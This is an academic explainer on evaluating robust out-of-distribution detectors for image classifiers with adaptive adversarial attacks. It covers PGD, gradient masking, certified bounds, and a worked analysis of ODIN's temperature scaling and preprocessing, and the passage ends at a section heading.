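# Adaptive attacks on robust out-of-distribution detectors, and whether their guarantees hold

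## What a robust out-of-distribution detector claims and how the claim is tested

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, has ten classes, including dogs, ships and trucks. A network trained on it returns one of those ten labels for every picture of the right size, even if the picture shows a chimpanzee, a house number or plain noise. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the label. Inputs of the kind the classifier learned to label are in-distribution, and inputs that belong to none of its classes are out-of-distribution. The detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means that the input looks more in-distribution. The system's operator sets a threshold, and inputs that score below it are rejected. Rejecting an input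 might mean calling a human operator or putting a machine into a safe state.

The simplest score comes straight from the classifier. Its last layer produces one number f_k(x) for each class k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_l exp(f_l(x))

The maximum softmax confidence, s(x) = max_k p_k(x), is the largest of these probabilities. With ten classes it cannot fall below 10%, which is its value when the network spreads its probability evenly. Using it as a detector relies on the network spreading its probability on unfamiliar inputs, which networks often fail to do. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that is overconfident about a photograph of a chimpanzee.

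A common remedy is outlier exposure, which adds a large collection of unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. It works well on unaltered pictures, and a network trained this way gives the chimpanzee a low confidence. But when Bitterwolf and his co-authors changed each pixel of the photograph by at most one hundredth of the brightness scale, which is hardly visible, the confidence went back up. The makers of a robust OOD detector claim that such small changes will not raise its confidence in this way.

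### Measuring separation

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers call AUC) is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Perfect separation gives 100% and random scoring gives 50%. The AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for research but less useful to anyone running a detector, who has to choose one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so a lower value is better.

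AUROC and FPR95 can leave different impressions of the same detector. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of house numbers, without any adversarial attack. Its AUROC was 93.8%, which sounds fine, but its FPR95 was 40.7%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted about two in five house numbers.

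### The threat model

Calling a detector robust means little without specifying what it is robust to. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every defence to come with a threat model, which states the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

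The usual capability in this field is a capped change to every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the adversary may change all the pixel values of an image, but none of them by more than a radius ε, and the result must still be a valid image. Written out, the adversary may replace x with any z for which

|z_i − x_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ z_i ≤ 1, for every pixel value i.

With a radius of 0.01, a pixel value of 0.995 can go anywhere from 0.985 to the maximum of 1. Radii differ with the data. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, used 8/255 for CIFAR-10, about 0.031, which is standard in work on attacking ordinary classifiers. An image file typically stores 256 levels of brightness, so the smaller CIFAR-10 radius is about two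 and a half levels and the larger one is eight. A radius of ε = 0.5 is too large to make sense because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the adversary can turn any picture into the same solid grey, and no detector can then tell the pictures apart.

A real adversary would not be limited to capped pixel changes, as Carlini and his co-authors acknowledge. They defend testing with such changes by arguing that a system that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. But a system that withstands them may still fail in those settings. They also borrow a rule from cryptography and assume that the adversary knows how the whole defence works, because its designers cannot count on keeping it secret.

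Studies of OOD detection differ in the goal they give the adversary. One kind of adversary alters OOD inputs to raise their scores, so that the detector accepts them. Another alters in-distribution inputs to lower their scores, so that the detector rejects them. A third does both.

Meinke and colleagues consider only changes to out-of-distribution inputs, reasoning that an invisible change should never turn an unrelated picture into a member of one of the classes. They find the right answer less clear when the change is made to an in-distribution input. A dog photograph with something like camera noise on it is still a dog photograph, but the detector should arguably reject one that carries a highly atypical pattern. They also want to avoid the loss of accuracy that robustness on in-distribution inputs tends to bring. Azizmalayeri and colleagues disagree, arguing that a change too small to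 affect what the picture shows leaves the right answer the same for both kinds of input. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes a similar position and objects to earlier work that treats adversarially altered samples as OOD.

This is a disagreement about what a detector is for. An experiment can show how much the choice matters, but it will not settle the disagreement. Azizmalayeri and his co-authors tested two detector scores on a vision transformer (a type of network) trained on CIFAR-10, under attack at a radius of 8/255. One was the maximum softmax confidence. The other was the Mahalanobis score, which depends on how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those of the training classes. The AUROCs were as follows.

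| Inputs the adversary alters | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| In-distribution only | 44.8% | 13.6% |
| OOD only | 17.2% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The softmax confidence is more robust if the adversary alters in-distribution inputs, the Mahalanobis score is more robust if the adversary alters OOD inputs, and neither is more robust if the adversary alters both. A paper that reported only the second row would therefore recommend the opposite detector from a paper that reported only the third. A value under 50% means that the OOD inputs now tend to outscore the in-distribution ones, so the detector does worse than chance.

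The AUROC in the bottom row is so low because it compares pairs of inputs, one in-distribution and one OOD, and an adversary who may alter both has in effect twice the budget. For example, suppose the in-distribution input scores 0.6, the OOD input scores 0.4, and an alteration can shift a score by up to 0.15. Raising the OOD score alone brings it to 0.55, which is still below 0.6. If the adversary also lowers the in-distribution score to 0.45, the order reverses.

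Results measured at different radii also can't be compared directly. Carlini and colleagues hold that two defences can be compared only under the same threat model, and that an attack must stay within the threat model of the defence it targets. An attack that succeeds by making larger changes than the defence was claimed to withstand is informative, but it does not refute the claim.

### Searching for a harmful alteration

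A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so nobody can try every image in the permitted region. Attackers follow the gradient instead, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the score changes. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Against an OOD input x it runs like this:

1. Choose a starting image inside the permitted region, either x itself or x with a little random noise.
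2. Compute the gradient of the detector score at the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move each pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the score.
4. Project back into the permitted region. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest value allowed, and do the same if it has left the range from 0 to 1.
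5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and return the image with the highest score found along the way.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇s(x_t)) )

Despite its name, the method climbs the gradient here because the adversary wants a higher score. For an in-distribution input, the plus sign becomes a minus to lower the score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set α to 2.5 × ε divided by the number of steps. At a radius of 8/255 with ten steps, each step moves a pixel value by 2/255, so ten steps can move it across the full permitted range. Stronger attacks refine the starting points and step sizes but use the same loop.

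Step 2 has to use the detector's own score, because an attack on the classifier tries to change the label, and the label can change while the score hardly moves. For example, the developers of OSAD (open-set adversarial defence) had tested it with attacks on the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that kind of attack, OSAD had an AUROC of 81.3%, but this fell to 54.4% when they attacked the detector score instead.

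PGD can also fail without producing an error. Where the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack returns the starting image unchanged, even though there may be a harmful image a short distance away. Gradient masking, sometimes called gradient obfuscation, is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker although harmful inputs still exist.

OOD detectors are unusually prone to gradient masking because their training rewards a score that is low and flat around OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe how, in ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, a whole layer can go to zero around an OOD image, making every gradient exactly zero. An accurate classifier is unlikely to be that flat around the images it was built to label, so attacks that work well on classifiers can give misleading results on OOD detectors. According to Carlini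 and colleagues, one warning sign is a gradient-free attack that outperforms a gradient-based one, since the gradient-based attack has more information and should do better.

The general way to overcome masking and similar obstacles is to use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. The attacker works out why a standard attack might fail against the detector and changes the starting point, the step or the objective accordingly. Carlini and his co-authors consider results against non-adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility".

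*TriScore* (2026) introduces a detector and then tests it against both non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. The adversary here has another goal, which is to make the classifier mislabel a picture without the detector flagging it. A number λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector, and λ = 0 gives it none. On the Swin-T network, that non-adaptive attack succeeded on 16.3% of inputs, while the attack at λ = 0.5 succeeded on 99.3%. With the most effective λ for each of the four networks tested, success rates were between 86% and 99%, and the paper states that the detector is not robust to this attack. At λ = 4, the success rate on Swin-T fell to 21.6%, presumably because the attack put too much of its effort into evading the detector and too little into changing the label. Testing only λ = 0 and λ = 4 would therefore have made the detector look much more robust than it is.

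### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

The quantity everyone would like to have is the worst-case AUROC, the AUROC when the adversary raises every OOD input to its highest possible score within the threat model. It is the probability that

s(x) > max s(z′), with the maximum over all permitted alterations z′ of z,

for a random in-distribution input x and a random OOD input z. The adversary gets the worst alteration of each image, and the measure then averages over images. Meinke and colleagues considered taking the single worst OOD image instead and dropped the idea, because one image with a high score would be enough to bring the figure close to zero.

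Computing that maximum exactly is out of reach for networks of this kind, so researchers close in on it from two sides.

An attack finds an image and its score, so the true maximum score for that input is at least this high. It may be higher, since a better attack might find a higher-scoring image. The AUROC computed from the attacked scores is called the adversarial AUROC, and the worst-case AUROC is at most the adversarial AUROC.

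A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated region can push the score past a stated value. Researchers can compute one by passing ranges of values through the network in place of single values. For the chimpanzee photograph, one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' networks comes with a certificate that no alteration within a radius of 0.01 can produce a confidence of 22.7% or more. The true maximum lies at or below the certified value, possibly far below it. Putting certified values into the formula gives the guaranteed AUROC, and the worst-case AUROC is at least that. So:

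guaranteed AUROC ≤ worst-case AUROC ≤ adversarial AUROC

An adversarial AUROC of 95% means that the worst-case AUROC is at most 95%, not that the detector withstands attacks 95% of the time.

Suppose four in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Pairing each of them with each of four OOD inputs gives sixteen pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the in-distribution input scores higher.

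| | Scores of the four OOD inputs | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.65, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 15 of 16 | 93.75% |
| After an attack | 0.95, 0.75, 0.55, 0.5 | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| Certified upper bounds | 0.97, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 | 8 of 16 | 50% |

Without an attack, only one of the 16 pairs is in the wrong order, the one with scores 0.6 and 0.65. After the attack, the first OOD input scores higher than all four in-distribution inputs, the second scores higher than two, and the last two score higher than none. That puts six pairs in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 62.5%. With the certified bounds, the four OOD inputs score higher than four, three, one and none of the in-distribution inputs, respectively. That puts eight pairs in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 50%. The worst-case AUROC therefore lies between 50% and 62.5%.

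The whole gap between 50% and 62.5% comes from two pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input. The attack raised the second OOD input to 0.75 and the proof bounds it at 0.85, so nobody knows whether it can pass the in-distribution input at 0.8. The third OOD input's maximum is likewise between 0.55 and 0.65, with an in-distribution input at 0.6. The exact maxima of the first and fourth are also unknown, but their rankings against the in-distribution inputs are settled. A better attack might lower the 62.5%, and a tighter proof might raise the 50%, but neither would change the other figure.

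The worst-case FPR95 can be bounded in the same way, but because lower values are better, the attack gives the lower bound and the certificate gives the upper bound. With only four in-distribution inputs, a threshold that accepts at least 95% of them must accept all four, so the threshold is 0.6. At that threshold, the detector accepts one of the four OOD inputs before the attack and two after it. The certified bounds guarantee the rejection of only one, so the worst-case FPR95 is between 50% and 75%.

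When a detector has no certificate, the only known ceiling on its confidence is 100%, so Meinke and colleagues report its guaranteed AUROC as 0. The zero means that nobody has proved anything about the detector, which could still be robust. As Carlini and colleagues stress, a certificate proves nothing about images other than those for which someone computed it. Even for those images, it covers only a specified region. The two ends of a published bracket, the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC under attack, may also come from different samples. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed guaranteed AUROCs on full test sets but ran their attacks on at most 1,000 images from each, because attacks take a lot of computation.

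### Ties

The usual definition of the AUROC counts a pair with equal scores as half, so a detector that returns the same score for every picture gets 50%, the same as random guessing. Bitterwolf and colleagues also define a conservative AUROC that counts ties as zero, which gives this detector 0%. Meinke and colleagues likewise use a formula that counts a pair only when the in-distribution score is higher.

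How ties are counted matters because softmax confidences sometimes round to exactly 100% at the precision of the computer. Suppose three of four in-distribution inputs have a score of exactly 1, the fourth has 0.9, and the only known upper bound for each of four OOD inputs is also 1. Twelve of the sixteen pairs are then ties. The usual rule counts each tie as half and gives a "guaranteed" AUROC of 37.5%, even though an upper bound of 1 rules out no possible score. The conservative rule counts each tie as zero and gives 0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked their published figures and found that the two rules agree on every one.

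## Analysis of two detector components: temperature scaling and input preprocessing

Some detectors are simple enough for an attacker to work out by hand whether to expect gradient masking. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced one of these, ODIN. Two of its components could plausibly hinder a gradient-based attack. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's outputs by a large number, which might make gradients too small to use, and input preprocessing applies a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere.

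ODIN is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it computes its score from an already trained classifier without retraining it. It takes the classifier's last-layer outputs f_1(x), ..., f_N(x), which researchers call logits, and divides each by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

S(x; T) = max_i exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

At T = 1 this is the maximum softmax confidence. Liang and his co-authors usually set T to 1000. ODIN also makes a small change to the image before scoring it:

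x̃ = x + η · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

The shift η was 0.0014 in most of the tests with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN rejects the image if S(x̃; T) is at or below a threshold.

Both components are designed to separate unaltered in-distribution images from unaltered OOD images. When the temperature T is large, the score is close to 1/(N − (N−1)·U/T), where N is the number of classes and U is the average gap between the top logit and the others. This gap tends to be wider for in-distribution images. At lower temperatures the score also depends on how unevenly the other logits are spread, which Liang and colleagues found makes detection worse. For example, a dog photograph has a "cat" logit close to the top and a "truck" logit far below it, so it scores lower than an OOD image with the same average gap but more evenly spread logits. A high temperature removes most of this effect. *A Unified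 Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as turning the softmax score back into a measure on the logits, and notes that the resulting scores are close to 1/N and may no longer be meaningful as confidences.

The preprocessing raises the score of every image. To first order, log S increases by η times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. This sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images, so they gain more. With both components, the DenseNet's FPR95 on cropped ImageNet images fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

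Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on unaltered photographs and random noise, and they do not claim that it resists an adversary. Adversarial attacks inspired ODIN's input preprocessing, which resembles the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. Robustness is still relevant because other researchers have added ODIN's components to their own detectors and measured higher AUROCs under attack.

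### What temperature does to the gradient

Write p for the score S(x; T). It has the form a/(a + b), where a = exp(f_top/T) comes from the top logit and b is the sum of the other exponentials. Raising the top logit changes a at the rate a/T and leaves b alone, so

∂p/∂f_top = (a/T) · b/(a + b)² = p(1 − p)/T

Temperature scaling divides the derivative by T, but it also moves p away from 1, which makes the factor p(1 − p) larger.

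With ten classes, one logit at 10 and the other nine at 0, the top softmax probability p at T = 1 is e^10/(e^10 + 9) = 0.9996, and its derivative with respect to the top logit is 0.00041. At T = 1000, p is e^0.01/(e^0.01 + 9) = 0.1009 and the derivative is 0.1009 × 0.8991/1000 = 0.000091. The derivative is only 4.5 times smaller at T = 1000, although dividing by T would by itself make it 1000 times smaller. If the gap between the top logit and the others is wide enough, the derivative is larger at T = 1000 than at T = 1.

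| Gap between the top logit and the other nine | Score at T = 1 | Derivative at T = 1 | Score at T = 1000 | Derivative at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.054 | 0.1005 | 0.000090 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.00041 | 0.1009 | 0.000091 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.000000019 | 0.1018 | 0.000091 |
| 30 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.1027 | 0.000092 |

When the gap exceeds about 11.5, the gradient is larger at T = 1000 than at T = 1, because the confidence at T = 1 saturates while the score at T = 1000 keeps rising at an almost constant rate.

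PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient is enough unless the computer rounds it to zero.

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the next number above 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ away, so adding anything under half of that to 1 gives exactly 1. To compute the softmax at T = 1, the software typically scales the top exponential to 1 and adds the other nine, each of which is then e^(−gap). These nine terms stop changing the sum at a gap of about 18.8 if the software sums them first, and at about 16.6 if it adds them to 1 one at a time. From there on, the computed confidence is exactly 1 and the computed value of p(1 − p) is exactly 0.

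The gradient with respect to the image usually stays nonzero at larger gaps. The derivative for each of the other logits is −p · p_j, where p_j is that class's probability, and a 32-bit number can still hold a p_j of this size. So the term that would raise the top logit drops out, while the terms that lower the other logits remain. Those terms round to zero at a gap of about 104, or about 87 on hardware that discards the very smallest numbers, and sign-based PGD stops moving altogether only then. At T = 1000 all these gaps are a thousand times wider, far larger than any an ordinary classifier produces.

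### Why the attacker's temperature matters

An attacker who leaves the temperature out is also following a different direction. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is

∇p = (p/T) · Σ_j p_j · (∇f_top − ∇f_j), summed over the other classes j.

The factor p/T is positive, so it does not affect the signs, but the weights p_j do. Suppose the logits are 10, 9 and eight zeros. At T = 1, 99.9% of the weight falls on the runner-up, so the attack mainly separates the top two classes. At T = 1000, each of the nine other classes gets roughly a ninth of the weight, so the attack widens the average gap between the top logit and the others.

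These two aims can conflict. If a change to the image keeps the top logit at 10 and moves all the others to 5, ordinary confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.94. But the average gap falls from 9 to 5, which lowers ODIN's score from 0.10081 to 0.10045. Because the detector uses ODIN's score, the image is now less likely to pass as in-distribution.

The search can also stall if the attacker maximises the ordinary confidence. In the example with nine equal logits, an ODIN threshold of 0.1023 corresponds to a gap of 25. When the attacker reaches a gap of 20, the confidence in 32-bit arithmetic is already exactly 1. No later image can score higher, so a PGD loop that keeps the best image found so far will return this one. ODIN gives it 0.1018 and rejects it. An attacker who maximises the tempered score can still measure an improvement at a gap of 20, and continues to 25 or more if the permitted region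 contains such an image.

An attack can also skip the softmax. The attack in *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) works on the ten logits computed from the preprocessed image, so softmax saturation does not affect it.

### Defensive distillation, an earlier case of saturation

Saturation had already made one defence, defensive distillation, look far stronger than it was. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* as a way to protect classifiers. The method trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network to imitate the first one's probabilities at that temperature. The second network's temperature is set back to 1 when it is put into use.

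The last step causes the saturation. To give the same probabilities, a network needs logits a hundred times larger at T = 100 than at T = 1. A gap between logits that was 1 after dividing by T is 100 without the division, close to where every derivative rounds to zero.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network and shrank the gradients behind the attack by a factor of 10³⁰. In a saturated softmax, the derivative falls roughly as e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the top two logits, so an extra gap of about 69 would shrink it that much. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), tested the fast gradient sign method on distilled classifiers of handwritten digits. At temperature T = 100, the attack succeeded on fewer than 1.5% of images. It uses only the signs of the gradients,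 so smaller gradients alone should not have stopped it. Presumably many of the gradients had rounded to exactly zero.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation by shrinking the inputs to the softmax inside the attack. With that and two other minor changes to a standard method, they got the network to assign a class of their choosing to 96.4% of digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an improved attack succeeded on every image under each of three measures of distance. The correlation between temperature and the average distance of adversarial images from the originals was −0.05, so temperature had made the older attacks fail without making the network any more robust.

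Distillation trains a network at a high temperature and runs it at 1, which saturates the softmax. ODIN instead takes a network trained at 1 and runs it at 1000, which brings the softmax out of saturation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that divides the logits by T before computing gradients. ODIN's score already includes this division, so an attacker who differentiates the actual score doesn't need to add it.

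### Whether the preprocessing hides anything

Let h(x) = S(x̃; T) be ODIN's complete score, where x̃ is the image plus η times a pattern of plus and minus ones. A small change to x leaves this pattern as it is, unless some entry of the gradient happens to cross zero. The derivative of the shift is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule gives

∇h(x) = ∇S, evaluated at x̃ instead of x.

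An attacker can compute the shift, treat it as a constant and take the gradient at the shifted image. This is exact except where an entry of the gradient used to compute the shift changes sign, which moves the corresponding pixel value by 2η. The shift is locally constant everywhere else because the sign function has zero derivative there. This zero derivative would mask the gradient if the score depended on x only through the sign function, but x̃ also contains x itself.

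This may seem to leave something out. ODIN gives a bonus to images with large gradients, and an attacker would want to increase that bonus too. But the gradient at x̃ already accounts for it. To first order, with s for the pattern of signs and H for the matrix of second derivatives of log S,

∇log S(x + ηs) ≈ ∇log S(x) + η · H · s

and H · s is the gradient of the sum of absolute gradient entries, which is what determines the bonus.

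Many defences contain components whose derivatives are missing or useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general method for attacking them, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real component on the forward pass, which computes the output, and replaces it with a differentiable substitute on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. BPDA and related techniques completely defeated six of the nine defences the paper examined from a 2018 machine learning conference, and partly defeated a seventh.

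When a component returns almost the same image it received, BPDA can use the identity function as the substitute and treat the derivative as 1. This is an approximation for most defences, but for ODIN it is exact except where the shift jumps, because the shift is constant between jumps.

A smooth substitute for the sign function adds information about its jumps. One option is tanh(k·u), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is steeper for larger k. Its derivative is noticeably above zero only when u is near zero, so the extra term indicates which changes to the image would flip the pixel shifts that are already close to flipping. The benefit is small because a flip moves a pixel value by 0.0028, usually where the score hardly depends on it. The extra term also requires second derivatives. The forward pass should still use the real sign function, because Athalye and colleagues found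 that substituting on both passes made the attack much less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

Wherever the jumps occur, ODIN's score for an image is the temperature-scaled score of another image at most 0.0014 away. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 can move the image 22 times as far. For an OOD image, the preprocessing shift helps the attacker by raising the score. For an in-distribution image whose score an attacker has lowered, the shift raises the score back a little. This may make ODIN slightly harder to beat at very small radii, because the shift changes the score itself rather than hiding gradients.

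Preprocessing that takes many gradient steps may resist attack better than ODIN's, which takes one. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) introduces a many-step defence for classifiers and tests it with BPDA at a radius of 0.031. BPDA found adversarial images when the defence took too few steps, and the paper presents taking more steps as the remedy.

### Two attacks on ODIN

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked ODIN using the DenseNet its developers had released, with T = 1000 and η = 0.0014. They ran 100 steps of PGD on OOD images only. For each image, they tried to raise the classifier's probability for a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class, expecting that an image classified with high confidence would also get past the detector. Before the attack, with a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, ODIN caught more than 78%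 of the images from every OOD source. The table gives the share of OOD images it accepted after the attack.

| Source of the OOD images | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 74.4% | 97.4% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 72.6% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, set a harder test in one respect, because their adversary altered both in-distribution and OOD images, but the changes were much smaller, with a main radius of 1/255, or one brightness level. The attack started from a random point and took ten steps, pushing the classifier's probabilities towards an even spread for in-distribution images and towards a single class for OOD images. They also trained a DenseNet on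 CIFAR-10, again with T = 1000 and η = 0.0014, and averaged the AUROC over six OOD datasets.

| Radius | Plain softmax confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.61% | 93.92% |
| 1/255 | 10.34% | 28.45% |
| 2/255 | 1.16% | 5.67% |
| 3/255 | 0.13% | 1.14% |
| 4/255 | 0.12% | 1.06% |

ODIN's FPR95 rose from 25.76% to 93.45% at the smallest radius. Its AUROC of 28.45% is well below chance, and a better attack could only lower it. ODIN is therefore not robust under this threat model, even to changes of one brightness level.

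### Masking or the wrong objective

ODIN's lead over the plain confidence remains unexplained. It grew from 2.3 points without an attack to 18.1 points at a radius of 1/255. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added ODIN to a network trained with outlier exposure, which raised its AUROC under attack from 25.13% to 34.29%. From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that temperature scaling and preprocessing provide some protection.

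The design of the attack suggests another reading, because it uses the ordinary softmax output, at T = 1, for both detectors. The attack therefore targeted the plain confidence score directly, but ODIN was tested on images optimised for plain confidence rather than for its own score.

The attack's objective is poorly matched to ODIN's score on OOD images. For an in-distribution image, the attack minimises the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and an even spread, which equals log Σ_j exp(f_j) minus the average logit. When one class dominates, this is almost exactly the top logit minus the average, or nine tenths of the gap U that ODIN measures, so this objective works well against ODIN and does not saturate. For an OOD image, the attack minimises the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Once one class dominates, the entropy is practically zero,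 and widening the average gap barely lowers it.

Part of the lead may still be real. The preprocessing can undo up to 0.0014 of a change of 0.0039, and an average over nine gaps may be harder to shift than the gap to the runner-up. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sehwag and colleagues report an attack on the complete ODIN score, so we don't know how much of the lead would survive one. The other results make a large effect unlikely. At a radius of 4/255 the lead is less than one point, and on a dataset of German traffic signs it is small even at 1/255, where ODIN scores 75.41% and the plain confidence scores 73.27%.

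The results also do not look like masking. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, including a success rate that does not rise as the attack radius grows. The success rate against ODIN rises steeply in both studies. A poor objective can exaggerate robustness without any masking, as *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found for classifiers. It examined 17 adversarially trained defences, and an attack with a better objective lowered the measured robustness of six by more than two points. The usual checks for masking would not have flagged the problem.

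Gomes (2022) argues in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* that gradient masking is a matter of degree. Ordinary softmax confidence (T = 1) fits that description, since it loses one term of its gradient at a logit gap of about 17 to 19 and the whole gradient at about 87 to 104. ODIN's temperature scaling removes this saturation. The evidence suggests that the attacks on ODIN were hampered by a poorly chosen objective but still succeeded.

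Gaussian noise is the one exception in the results of Sehwag and colleagues. Even at a radius of 16/255, ODIN on the DenseNet accepted only 4.2% of the altered noise images. Under the same attack, ODIN on a Wide ResNet accepted close to 100%. Both setups used ODIN's two components, so the difference has to come from the networks.

The same study contains a more likely case of masking, in a different detector whose classifier had been trained to assign equal probability to every class on synthetic OOD images. When the radius doubled, the share of altered ImageNet pictures that this detector accepted rose only from 46.4% to 47.5%, and it stayed well short of 100% even with no limit on the changes. Sehwag and colleagues suspected uninformative gradients. They could not use BPDA to replace the component responsible, because the gradients came from the trained network itself.

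## How attacks are fitted to a particular detector

If training has made a network's score flat around OOD images, the attacker has to change where the search starts, how far it moves at each step or what it maximises. The right change depends on how the detector works.

### Flat regions

Suppose an image has a single pixel value x, and the detector score is

s(x) = max(0, x − 0.2)

The OOD image is x = 0 and the radius is 0.3, so the adversary can choose any value from 0 to 0.3. The score stays at 0 until x passes 0.2, so the gradient at the starting image is zero and PGD never moves. It reports a maximum score of 0 however many steps it runs. A search that starts at the edge of the region, x = 0.3, immediately finds the true maximum score of 0.1.

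A random start would probably work here too. One draw from the range 0 to 0.3 has a one in three chance of landing above 0.2, and five draws all miss only 13% of the time. Random starts are much less useful with many pixels. Suppose the original image is black and 28 × 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, and the score is max(0, m − 0.2), where m is the average of the 784 pixel values. If the attacker draws each pixel value at random from 0 to 0.3, the average will be around 0.15, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. An average of 0.2 is sixteen standard deviations away, so no realistic number of restarts will reach it. But setting every pixel to 0.3 still gives a score of 0.1, so the attacker has to choose the starting image deliberately.

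Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks, called GOOD, to lower a certified upper bound on the confidence around OOD images. They attacked these networks with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, using 500 steps from each of five random starts. On MNIST, where the radius was 0.3, the attack often got stuck at the start because random noise of up to 0.3 had moved the image into a region where the network was completely flat. They therefore limited the initial noise to 0.01.

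This didn't solve the problem, because most of the OOD images in the MNIST tests were already in flat regions. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore added a starting point that raises the image's contrast as far as the threat model allows. At a radius of 0.3, every pixel value above 0.7 goes to 1, and every other value falls by 0.3, stopping at 0. They found that these high-contrast images were more likely to have usable gradients, presumably because MNIST digits are bright strokes on a black background.

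Meinke and colleagues, who worked with colour photographs, did the opposite and started by moving every pixel value as far towards middle grey as the radius allowed. This start works for the black image above because it sets every pixel to 0.3, whereas raising the contrast leaves the image black. They also used three uniformly random starts and three copies of the original image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0001.

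### Moving without losing the gradient

An attack that starts where the gradient is useful can still step into a flat region. Suppose the score is max(0, 0.05 − |x − 0.25|), which is positive only between 0.2 and 0.3, and the adversary can choose any x from 0 to 0.4. If the attack starts at x = 0.21, where the score is 0.01, a step of 0.1 towards the peak overshoots to 0.31. The score and the gradient are both zero there, so ordinary PGD stops moving.

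Both groups addressed this with backtracking, in a 200-step PGD attack that starts with a step size of 0.1. If a step raises the score, the attack multiplies the step size by 1.1; otherwise it undoes the step and halves the step size. It takes about seven successful steps to undo one halving. The attack also uses a momentum of 0.9, so each step carries over nine tenths of the previous movement.

If we ignore momentum, the first step of the backtracking attack in the example fails, so the search returns to 0.21 and takes a step of 0.05 to 0.26, where the score is 0.04. The step size then grows to 0.055. Steps of 0.055 and 0.0275 back towards the peak both overshoot and lower the score, so the attack undoes them. A step of about 0.014 reaches 0.246, where the score is 0.046, close to the maximum of 0.05.

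### Starting points from other networks

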